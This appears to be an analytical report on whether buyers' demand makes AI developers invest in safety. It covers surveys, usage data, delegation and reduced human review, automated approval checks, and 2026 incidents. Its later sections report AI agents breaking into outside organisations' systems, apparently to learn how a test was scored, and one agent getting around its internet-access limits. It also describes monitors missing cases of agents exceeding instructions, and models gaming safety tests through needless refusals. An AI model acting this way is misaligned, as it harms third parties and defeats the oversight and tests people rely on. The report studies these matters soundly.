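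The case does not show that customers were indifferent to safety. Some may have thought the mistake was unlikely to happen again, as an air passenger might after a crash. CrowdStrike began to release such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they arrived, which sacrificed some speed for safety. It did so even though few customers had left, perhaps because it feared that a second failure would drive customers away. It is not yet clear whether CrowdStrike will keep the slower process if nothing goes wrong for several years.

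### Which of these features AI markets share

The table shows how fully each market has the three features that should help demand protect safety. Feedback counts as frequent if customers often learn about the risk from their own experience.

| Market | Simple public grade | Harm falls on the buyer | Frequent feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Not in these studies | Yes, for passengers | No |
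| Restaurants with grade cards | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Heart surgery with report cards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cars with crash ratings | Yes | Yes, for occupants | No |
| Business software security | Not usually | In part | No |
| AI: ordinary errors | In part | Mostly | Yes |
| AI: rare disasters | No | In part | No |

Buyers don't necessarily demand safety just because they would bear the harm. Air passengers have as much at stake as anyone, yet they reacted weakly and briefly to crashes. Diners in Los Angeles didn't need frequent feedback from their own illnesses because inspectors visited each restaurant about twice a year and graded it. The grades made the greatest difference to what customers did, but only accurate grades can make customers safer.

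Safety indices that grade AI developers give buyers something like the Los Angeles restaurant cards. But a public inspector issued those cards after examining the kitchen, and they used one format and hung where customers would see them when choosing where to eat. The indices mostly grade policies and disclosures, and a company can buy access to a model without looking at one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an independent safety result for each model, shown next to its price.

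Crash tests are a better guide to what such a grade could measure, since testers can also put an AI model in dangerous situations on purpose. But like the makers of the small SUVs, a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass it and leave similar dangers untouched. It could also copy the surgeons by making the model refuse any request that looks difficult. The model would then score well on safety without helping customers whose requests are unusual but legitimate. Testers can make both tactics harder by changing the tests without notice and counting needless refusals.

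Like pedestrians hit by a car, victims of AI-made intimate images or of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model are harmed by someone else's use of a product. A rating can protect such people only if it counts harm to outsiders and if buyers or regulators care about the overall score, as happened with Europe's star ratings for cars.

Airlines are the best parallel for rare AI disasters, and AI may share their advantage of having expert customers. Rose points out that aircraft manufacturers sell to airlines, which have expert staff, and that passengers are only indirect customers. Some AI deployers also employ specialists, who can question a developer in more detail than the public could. But a deployer may be choosing a model that is only a few weeks old, while airlines buy aircraft that stay in service for decades and have long accident records. Airlines also operate under a regulator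 that can ground a whole fleet.

AI has most in common with business software, because the customers are often the same companies and one update can reach all of them at once. A deployer that has built its products around one model may find it costly to switch to another developer's, but less costly if its software is designed to let it swap models. The easier it is to switch, the more business a developer risks losing after a failure that customers can trace to it.

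## What do AI buyers say they want, and what do they pay for?

In surveys, buyers say they want accurate and secure AI systems, and their purchases suggest that they also care a great deal about capability and price. Neither the surveys nor the purchases show how much buyers would pay for a lower risk of disaster. The surveys don't include a direct question about this, and when a company switches from one AI model to another, capability, price, brand and safety all change at once.

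### What buyers tell surveyors

AlphaSense, which sells AI research tools to financial and other businesses, surveyed 1,028 people between May and July 2026. All had a say in how their organisations used AI, and most worked in the United States. AlphaSense's *AI Trust Is Rising in Finance and Business* (2026) reports that they ranked accuracy as the feature they needed most, ahead of data privacy and security, output quality, ease of use and speed. Some 62 percent said a bad AI output had hurt them, for example by leading them to cite a wrong statistic (30 percent), quote an invented source (21 percent) or make a wrong decision (20 percent). The ranking supports AlphaSense's own marketing of "decision-grade AI", meaning answers that cite their sources.

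This kind of accuracy is visible reliability rather than protection against tail risk. In the survey, 79 percent of users said they always or often check what AI tools give them. Checking can catch a wrong revenue figure, but it won't show how often the system might send a client's confidential files to a stranger. Of the ranked features, only data privacy and security comes close to addressing tail risk, and it placed below accuracy. Respondents also took risks themselves. According to AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026), 51 percent used AI tools that their IT departments had not approved, and 46 percent judged AI's value mainly by productivity gains.

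In a larger survey, Gartner Digital Markets asked 3,385 software buyers in 11 countries in August 2025 how boldly their companies adopt AI. Jain (2026), in *AI Adoption in Software Market*, describes 69 percent as balanced adopters, who want "innovation but also reliability", and 24 percent as aggressive adopters, who accept some risk to get ahead of competitors. This is weak evidence that most buyers favor caution, because calling a company balanced commits it to nothing and few managers would admit to being reckless. The survey did not ask what buyers would give up for reliability.

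Jain also found that 33 percent of buyers who were disappointed with their software had adopted AI aggressively, compared with 17 percent of satisfied buyers. Haste may have caused the disappointment, or the aggressive adopters may have attempted harder projects. Gartner Digital Markets sells marketing services to software companies, and Jain's advice to them includes collecting reviews on its own websites. G2 Digital Markets' *State of Software Buying in 2026* reports the same number of respondents and the same headline budget figure, so it is probably based on the same survey.

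*Buyer Behavior Report 2025* (2025), from the review website G2, surveyed 1,169 business software buyers in April 2025. It found that 49.5 percent of companies with 1,000 to 5,000 employees had switched software supplier within a year to get better AI features. This figure is widely repeated as nearly half of large companies, but it applies only to that size group. The share was 32 percent among companies with up to 250 employees and about 41 percent in the remaining groups. The most common reason for switching was better insights and decisions, at 21.9 percent. Only 3.1 percent gave security and risk as the reason.

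This is weaker evidence against the optimists than it seems, because the question was about switching *for AI features* and so left out any company that changed supplier because the old one was unsafe. It also covered suppliers of all kinds of business software, from accounting to sales, not only AI developers. G2 has a stake in the subject, because it advises software companies to build up their presence on review sites like its own.

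G2 also found that nearly three in four companies set stricter requirements for AI software than for other software. But the share whose IT security requirements were "much stricter" fell from 48 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, which G2 attributes to growing confidence in managing the risks. Customers can keep a developer from offsetting its safety gains by raising their standards as systems improve, but these buyers seem to have relaxed theirs.

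Buyers' habits also favour qualities they can judge quickly. Forrester's *The State of Business Buying* reports that more than 60 percent of business buyers try a product before they commit, rising to 78 percent for purchases of $10 million or more. In G2's *2026 Buyer Behavior Report*, seven in ten buyers said the pace of AI was pushing them towards shorter contracts. Shorter contracts let customers sooner leave a developer that is unreliable, but also one that has delayed its next model for more testing.

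### What buyers use

Much of the public data on what buyers use comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets people send requests to hundreds of AI models and switch between them easily. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and developers charge for.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens and found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, grew to about a third of use by late 2025. Their use jumped when developers released strong new ones, and much of the increase lasted. The records include the model, time and length of each request and the user's billing country, so they can show which models people choose and how long they keep using them. They cannot show why, because the researchers could not see the requests or answers, and so could not tell whether an answer was right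 or safe. The researchers work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

New releases offer a better chance to learn what users value, because they suddenly change users' options. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each new model gained most of its early users within weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced Anthropic's previous model, while use of the two Gemini models grew without an obvious fall in the use of rival models. Many apps used several developers' models at once.

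Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it cost more ($3 per million input tokens, against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4 percent, against 72.9 percent). Its users apparently cared about something besides price and test scores, which Fradkin suggests could be brand, a better fit with particular coding tools, or qualities that benchmarks miss. Safety could be one of those qualities, but the data contain no evidence that it is. Google also limited how much people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro at first, which would have reduced its use even if people preferred it.

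Fradkin's method compares use before and after a release, so it works only if nothing else important happened at the same time and the release itself did not draw people to OpenRouter. Even then, it measures the response to the whole model. If a new model is more capable, cheaper and safer than the last, the method cannot show how much of the extra demand came from each improvement.

More recently, the best-known American models have lost much of their share of use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in a week of January 2026 but 23 percent in a week of July. Use of these models nearly tripled in those six months, but total use grew almost eightfold.

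Tokens measure text rather than spending, so token shares can't show on their own that users gave up the big developers' safeguards to save money. An earlier study that Taboga cites found that in mid-2025 closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If those prices still held and every other model were open, the big developers' 23 percent of tokens would account for about 71 percent of spending. Open models also differ from closed ones in more than price and safety, since a company can run them on its own computers and adapt them to its own work.

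OpenRouter's users also aren't typical businesses. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and invoices, can see which AI suppliers its American customers pay. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that only 5.8 percent of businesses that spent money on AI in June 2026 used services like OpenRouter that give access to many models. Of those businesses, 93.2 percent also paid Anthropic and 85.8 percent paid OpenAI. They spent a median of $248 per employee that month, about 23 times as much as the typical business that pays for AI. A shift on OpenRouter may therefore show how heavy users assign their cheaper tasks, and be weak evidence of which developer a hospital or an insurer trusts.

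One case in Taboga's paper comes closer to a choice about safety. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI acknowledged that its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, could be too proactive when instructions were ambiguous and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Soon after the release, Moonshot still had more demand than it could serve and had to pause new subscriptions. Buyers may have thought the problem minor or never read about it.

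### How to find out what safety is worth to buyers

A choice experiment could separate safety from everything else. Researchers would show purchasing managers pairs of AI systems, hide the developers' names and vary each feature at random. One pair might look like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 97% | 97% |
| Longest task it can handle | 4 hours | 4 hours |
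| Price per task | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| Chance per task of destroying company records | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The systems differ only in price and tail risk, so a manager who picks B is paying 10 cents for safety. By varying the price difference, researchers can find the point at which half the managers choose each system. Suppose that point is 10 cents. The lower risk prevents nine disasters in every million tasks, so we can work out how costly a disaster would have to be to justify the price:

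implied cost of a disaster = extra price ÷ reduction in risk = $0.10 ÷ 0.000009 ≈ $11,000

If losing its records would cost the company $1 million, the safer system would be worth up to $9 more per task. Managers who knew the risk but would pay only 10 cents more would be greatly undervaluing safety. In that case, better information alone would not make the market reward safer developers.

The same experiment could also test offsetting directly. Researchers would tell managers that a safety gain has halved the tail risk of a system they already use. The managers would then choose between the current system with the lower risk and a more capable version with the old risk, both at the same price. The share who prefer the more capable version would show how many customers want the developer to trade the safety gain for more capability.

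People don't have to pay for what they choose in a hypothetical, so a study of real purchases would be stronger. A developer could offer the same model with and without an extra safeguard and vary the price difference at random. An independent tester could also give a random half of a group of companies its results on rare, severe failures before they buy. If those companies bought safer models than the rest, lack of information would explain part of the weak demand. None of the surveys or usage studies above varies safety in this way.

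### Why did businesses choose Anthropic?

Anthropic's growth is the most disputed example of safety helping to sell AI. The company presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, and its share of business customers has risen quickly. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* put that share at 19.5 percent of American businesses on Ramp in January 2026, up from about 4 percent a year earlier. By April, Anthropic had passed OpenAI, with 34.4 percent to OpenAI's 32.3 percent, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026).

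In an article on Anthropic's success, VentureBeat argues that companies choose Claude models because Anthropic's safety work makes the models more predictable. The methods that stop a model from deceiving people supposedly also keep its behaviour steady from one version to the next. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.2 only a month after GPT-5.1, and a business with thousands of employees may have to revise its instructions and procedures when a model's behaviour changes. If VentureBeat is right, customers penalise hasty releases even when nothing dangerous happens, which would give a developer a good commercial reason not to spend safety gains on speed.

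Some customers mention safety. An engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks, where 2,500 developers use Claude, told VentureBeat that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more" than other developers and discussed security in every meeting. The software company GitLab praised Claude for limiting distracting, unsafe or deceptive behaviour. But Palo Alto Networks also reported building new features 20 to 30 percent faster with Claude. Other customers in the VentureBeat article mention quicker paperwork, a fast return on investment or better writing.

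The article has little evidence for the link between safety work and predictability. It compares the 153-page system card for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 60-page card for GPT-5, but a longer document doesn't make a model safer. The Princeton researchers who measured reliability found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were about equally reliable. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic gets 40 percent of business spending on language models and OpenAI gets 27 percent, but those figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

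*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) gives a different explanation. It reports a survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, of 100 senior executives at very large companies, who were not a random sample. The executives consistently said they adopted Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis because the models' capabilities had improved rapidly. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in the survey used Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models at the time, while 46 percent of OpenAI's used GPT-5.2.

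That comparison makes capability look like a stronger explanation than it is. When a16z published the survey, GPT-5.2 had been on sale for less than two months and Sonnet 4.5 for about four. Many of Anthropic's customers were also new and would naturally start with a recent model, while OpenAI's older customers had working systems and saw no need to change them. The newest model may also be more dependable as well as more capable. Fifty-four percent of the executives said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had sped up their adoption of AI, and one reason they gave was greater trust because of accuracy.

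In *How did Anthropic do it?*, Ramp's economist gives a third explanation, which depends on neither safety nor capability alone. He writes that Claude was popular early on with engineers and other enthusiasts, who then brought it into their companies. Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of first-time business buyers who chose between it and OpenAI. His account explains how Claude spread but not why the enthusiasts liked it.

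Individual users give similar reasons to the executives. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from online technology communities about seven AI assistants. The 45 Claude users who rated their reasons for choosing it put suitability for work tasks first and answer quality second. The list of reasons included content policy but not safety.

Customers say they choose models mainly for capability on everyday work, though safety is the deciding factor for some, such as security companies. Price has also become more important. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that some businesses now make cheaper models the default for all staff because these do the work well enough. The most advanced models' share of tokens peaked at 53 percent in August 2026 and then fell to 45 percent. These customers' demand for capability may be starting to level off, which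 would weaken one motive for rushing out the next model. But they are keeping the savings or using them to do more work, and there is no sign that they are spending them on safety.

### Did outages slow Anthropic's growth?

Every customer can see uptime, the share of the time that a service is available, so if buyers reward any kind of reliability, they should reward this one. A service with 99 percent uptime is unavailable for about seven hours a month, and one with 99.9 percent for about 44 minutes.

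Yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI while Claude's service was struggling. In May 2026 Ramp described weeks of frequent outages, limits on how much customers could use Claude, and growing complaints about its answers. In the same article, Ramp reported that Anthropic's share of businesses had just risen 3.8 percentage points in a month, while OpenAI's had fallen 2.9. By August Anthropic was at 43.8 percent and OpenAI at 39.8.

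Outages did not stop Anthropic's growth, but they may have slowed it. Nobody knows how many customers it would have gained with a dependable service. The growth may also have caused the outages, because Anthropic was short of computing power and each new customer used more of it. In that case, a popular service would have poor uptime even if its customers hated outages. Ramp's measure also counts a business as a customer as long as it pays something, so it would miss a company that kept its subscription but sent half its work elsewhere.

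Anthropic responded to the complaints by resetting customers' usage limits in April and making a deal with SpaceX for more computing power. Customers could see the failure and Anthropic spent money to fix it, but the risk of rare, severe failures doesn't create that kind of pressure.

Buyers can also protect themselves from outages by using models from more than one developer. In a16z's survey, 81 percent of companies were testing or using at least three model families. If two services each have 99 percent uptime and fail independently, both will be down at once for about four minutes a month. A company with a backup can tolerate an unreliable supplier, so it has less reason to pay for a better one. But a backup doesn't undo mistakes, such as a payment the first model has already sent to the wrong account.

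### Safeguards that annoy customers

Some safety measures make a product worse for the people who pay for it. When Awan and colleagues asked users for their biggest frustration with AI assistants, 22.4 percent of the 170 answers mentioned invented facts and 15.3 percent mentioned censorship or needless refusals. Complaints about refusals were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude. The 26 people who scored their reasons for using Grok, xAI's assistant, rated its content policy highest. The researchers conclude that Grok attracts people who find other assistants too restrictive.

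These were individual users, recruited mostly through Reddit, so the figures may not apply to businesses. A bank may be glad that its website chatbot refuses to give strangers legal advice or repeat insults, but a security company that wants a model to analyse malicious software could find the same caution useless. Awan and colleagues also describe a direct tradeoff between invented facts and needless refusals. That seems too strong, since a model can learn to refuse fewer legitimate requests without making up more facts.

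Developers must, however, trade off blocking misuse against serving honest customers. Suppose that 100 of every million requests to a model come from criminals. A filter stops 90 of them but also blocks 1 percent of legitimate requests, or about 10,000. Customers experience those refusals, while the people the filter protects are mostly not customers and never learn of it. If the developer loosens the filter, it might block 0.2 percent of legitimate requests and stop 60 criminal ones. Needless refusals would then fall to about 2,000, improving the product for nearly all paying customers, but the criminal requests that get through would rise from 10 to 40.

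If researchers developed a more accurate filter that stopped 90 criminal requests while blocking only 0.2 percent of legitimate ones, the developer could satisfy its customers without allowing more misuse. Even customers who don't care about misuse would have a reason to pay for that research, because it would spare them 8,000 needless refusals in every million requests.

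## Do customers turn more reliable AI into more autonomy?

Customers seem to give AI systems more autonomy as they come to trust them, at least in software development, where the evidence is best. A reliable system is worth paying for partly because it needs less supervision. A company whose staff check every answer saves little labour, however good the answers are. Demand for reliability could therefore offset safety gains by itself, if customers pay for a system that makes fewer errors and then stop looking for the ones that remain.

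### Why deployers limit autonomy

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that most deployers gave AI agents little freedom. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial. Of the 60 survey respondents who said how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68 percent said at most 10, and 47 percent said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the agent's tasks in advance. Some agents could only read data, or could only suggest actions for an engineer to carry out.

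The teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control, and unreliability was a major reason. Survey respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge more often than anything else. Yet 80 percent had built their agents to increase productivity, 72 percent to reduce hours of human work, and only 12 percent to reduce risk. If agents became more reliable, most of these deployers would have a reason to supervise them less.

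Pan and colleagues did not test whether customers would give more reliable agents more autonomy, and they suggest that human oversight may last as a deliberate choice. Their sample leans towards their own professional contacts. The agents also ran on 2025 models, so the limits on how many steps they can take may have loosened since.

### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including many through its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured autonomy partly by how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, though that threshold later fell somewhat. The increase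 was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed as well as better models.

At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before most actions by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

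Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, so interruptions would rise as approvals stopped even if people paid less attention overall. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 percent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Users also can't interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a database in under a second.

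Individual users may change less than the comparison suggests, because anyone who completes 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually heavy user and may have been willing to skip approvals from the start.

The closest look at how supervision changes as reliability improves comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But they may have been watching just as closely and intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes.

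Among businesses that build their own products on Claude, people were involved in 87 percent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether people were involved, and Claude could not see any checks that customers made later. Use is also growing. A later Anthropic study found that it averaged 20 hours a week per Claude Code user, so even a small risk per action can add up.

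### Safeguards that replace approvals

Developers now sell safeguards partly as a way for users to supervise less. A sandbox, for example, confines an agent to certain files and internet connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84 percent in the company's internal use, and advertises the feature as making Claude Code more secure and more autonomous. Users give up some of the added protection when they approve fewer actions, but the sandbox still limits the harm from an error that nobody notices.

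Another approach is to have a second AI model do the approving. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this approach in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox stays the same, but a reviewer agent, instead of the user, decides whether Codex may act outside it. OpenAI's safety reason for the change is that tired or inexperienced people approve commands they don't understand. Its commercial reason is that a team of agents cannot keep stopping work to wait for permission.

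Anthropic introduced a similar check as a trial feature for team customers, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature only in isolated environments. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check had missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude went dangerously beyond its instructions. Anthropic called the feature a substantial improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been approving each action carefully.

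In August 2026 Anthropic nevertheless made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that few people were approving carefully. Users approved 97 percent of requests, and a quarter of sessions began with approvals switched off. The company also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89 percent. Testers also became less careful, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 requests.

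These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the testers were not risking their own code. If the figures are roughly right, customers could hand over much more work and still be safer. The testers let 86 percent of dangerous commands through and the check let 11 percent through, so Claude could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the harm returned to its old level. Anthropic says that business customers' employees who use the check finish about 25 percent more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase. But a careful person who stops 95 percent of dangerous commands would see more than twice as many get through after switching to the check.

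Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Claude had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But whether more autonomy offsets the lower rate depends on total harm, and Anthropic did not report how many sessions each group ran or how much work Claude did in them. An automated check also misses the same kinds of problems for every customer, while tired people miss different ones.

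### More code and less human review

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active programmer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI use was only one cause of this increase. Comparing programmers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers link AI use to about 1.46 times as many pull requests.

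Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that the company merged slipped from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, stayed about the same. But people reviewed much less of the code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

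The company's total number of pull requests also grew 3.1 times as large. For every 100 it used to handle, 11 had no human review. It now handles 310 in the same time, and about 99 have none, so the amount of code checked only by its author has grown about ninefold.

Risk can grow even if the revert rate holds steady, because more code changes at the same rate mean more failures. He et al. estimate that AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per programmer. They also warn that reverts miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. Someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, which may take longer if nobody read the code. The records include about 59,000 pull requests labelled as written by AI. The researchers did not check whether any of these caused a disaster, but even if none did, that would only rule out a disaster rate above about one in 20,000.

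The company may also have cut human review because reviewers could not keep up, rather than because AI had become more reliable. Pull requests had grown twice as fast as the number of reviewers, so much of the cut may not have been offsetting.

Other software projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source software, most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as running fleets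 of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent, but their rate was only about 50 percent before such agents existed.

### Twice as reliable, with twice as many unsupervised errors

Suppose an agent performs 50,000 actions a month for a company, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The company leaves 10,000 of the actions unsupervised, so it should expect 10 unsupervised errors a month. The AI developer then halves the error rate, and in response the company lets the agent perform 40,000 actions unsupervised. Expected unsupervised errors double to 20. They would have fallen to 5 if the company had changed nothing, so the offset rate for unsupervised errors is 300 percent.

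But supervisors also miss errors, so the effect on total harm depends on what share they were catching. The table compares supervisors who catch 90 percent of errors with supervisors who catch 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did.

| Errors that get through each month | Careful supervisors | Inattentive supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 14 | 45 |
| Improvement, same supervision | 7 | 22 |
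| Improvement, four times as many unsupervised actions | 20.5 | 24 |
| Offset rate | 193% | 9% |

A company that stops supervising its agent keeps most of the safety gain if the supervision was mostly a formality, but if it was careful, the company ends up with more errors than it had with the less reliable agent. A study that counts only approvals therefore cannot measure how much risk customers have added.

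### When delegation makes sense

Extra errors can be worth accepting, since delegation frees people for other work. Suppose that checking an action takes $1 of an employee's time and catches 90 percent of errors, and that each error that gets through costs the company $500. When one action in 250 is wrong, a check prevents an expected loss of $1.80, so it is worth making. When the agent improves to one error in 500, a check prevents only 90 cents, so the company stops checking. Errors that get through then rise from one in 2,500 actions to one in 500, but the company's total cost per action, including checks and errors, falls from $1.20 to $1.

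Suppose each error also costs other people $2,000, perhaps because the agent leaks their personal data. Unless a law, contract or insurer makes the company pay, it will still stop checking, and the combined cost to everyone will rise from $2 per action to $5. This is a realistic danger, since 69 percent of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieved confidential data, and the teams they interviewed put correct output ahead of security. Those teams did restrict agents more tightly when dealing with outside customers, whose trust the company could lose, but people who are not customers have no such influence.

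Rare disasters can make dropping checks a bad choice even for a company that bears every loss itself. A disaster that costs $10 million and happens once in a million actions adds $10 to the expected cost of each unchecked action. A $1 check would be worthwhile even if it caught only a quarter of such disasters. But a company that has never had such a disaster may cancel the check anyway.

A company could check only the actions that can't be undone. Anthropic classed 0.8 percent of the actions in its autonomy study as irreversible. If each check cost $1, checking just those would cost $8 per 1,000 actions, compared with $1,000 for checking every action. The company would need to recognise the irreversible actions in advance. People might also check more carefully if agents asked them less often and about bigger decisions. Claude Code's users refused 3 percent of requests to approve a single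 action but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude submitted for approval.

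## Do safety failures cost AI developers business?

From July 2026 onwards, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies' revenue grew by almost half that summer, although OpenAI's stopped growing in the autumn. So much else changed in the same months that nobody can say how much business the companies lost because of the incidents. The consequences were clearer when buyers disliked a safeguard. Anthropic redesigned one because customers complained, and when it refused to drop another, the US government told federal agencies to stop using the company's models.

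### What the agents did

OpenAI's case became public first. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

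On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during security tests it had set up wrongly. The incidents went back to April, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth. Later that month OpenAI reported that agents had probed US government websites, and that one had got around the limits on its internet access during training. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns.

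The break-ins happened during the developers' own tests, and the victims were outside organisations. Customers who used the same companies' models for ordinary work, such as banks, lost nothing, but they learned that the developers had failed to contain their agents, which might make them worry about the agents they were buying. The months after the disclosures therefore test how customers respond to news of a tail risk that hasn't yet harmed them. Even customers who are harmed may stay, as most of CrowdStrike's did after its faulty update.

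### Revenue before and after

Hugging Face announced the attack two weeks into the third quarter, so comparing that quarter's revenue with the previous quarter's is a rough test. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and Anthropic's by about 45 percent. The second-quarter figures in the table are calculated from those growth rates.

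| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $6.7 billion | $10 billion | nearly 50% |
| Anthropic | about $11.6 billion | $16.8 billion | about 45% |

The two companies calculate revenue differently, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals. OpenAI's incident involved hundreds of agents, yet its sales were recovering from a period of slower growth, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's growth had slowed from more than 140 percent in the second quarter. If customers punished developers in proportion to the size of their incidents, we would expect the opposite.

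Estimates for shorter periods are less reliable. On 13 August The Business Times reported that OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the rate near $70 billion. That would mean a rise of about 75 percent in under seven weeks. The figure later came down to $50 billion, and *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes part of the difference to accounting. The lower figure still implies a rise of about 25 percent, which gives no sign that customers were leaving in large numbers.

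OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). This is the best sign that the incidents lost OpenAI business, because growth stopped after its September disclosures. But OpenAI had also just shelved its next flagship model for safety reasons, and it had been cutting prices. If customers held back because there was no new flagship to buy, OpenAI lost their business by being cautious rather than because of the incidents.

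### Other explanations for the figures

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September, between the August and September estimates. Astra may have attracted more spending than the incidents drove away. But it was on sale for less than four weeks of the third quarter, and Blake credits that quarter's growth in business sales to coding tools, the workplace product ChatGPT Work and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

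Numbers like these could hide a large loss. If OpenAI's revenue would have grown by 60 percent without the incidents, instead of the actual 50 percent, the incidents would have cost it about $670 million in three months.

Anthropic's slowdown also has several possible causes. thezvi blames a data retention rule that customers disliked, the poor reception of three Claude models, the strength of Astra and perhaps a seasonal dip, but does not list the break-ins.

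Government action had disrupted Anthropic's sales just before the disclosures. In June the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) describes media reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities and taken their findings to the White House. Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also sells rival models, so analysts disagreed about its motives. If the reports are right, Anthropic lost sales because of a weakness in a safeguard, but through a government order rather than customers' choices.

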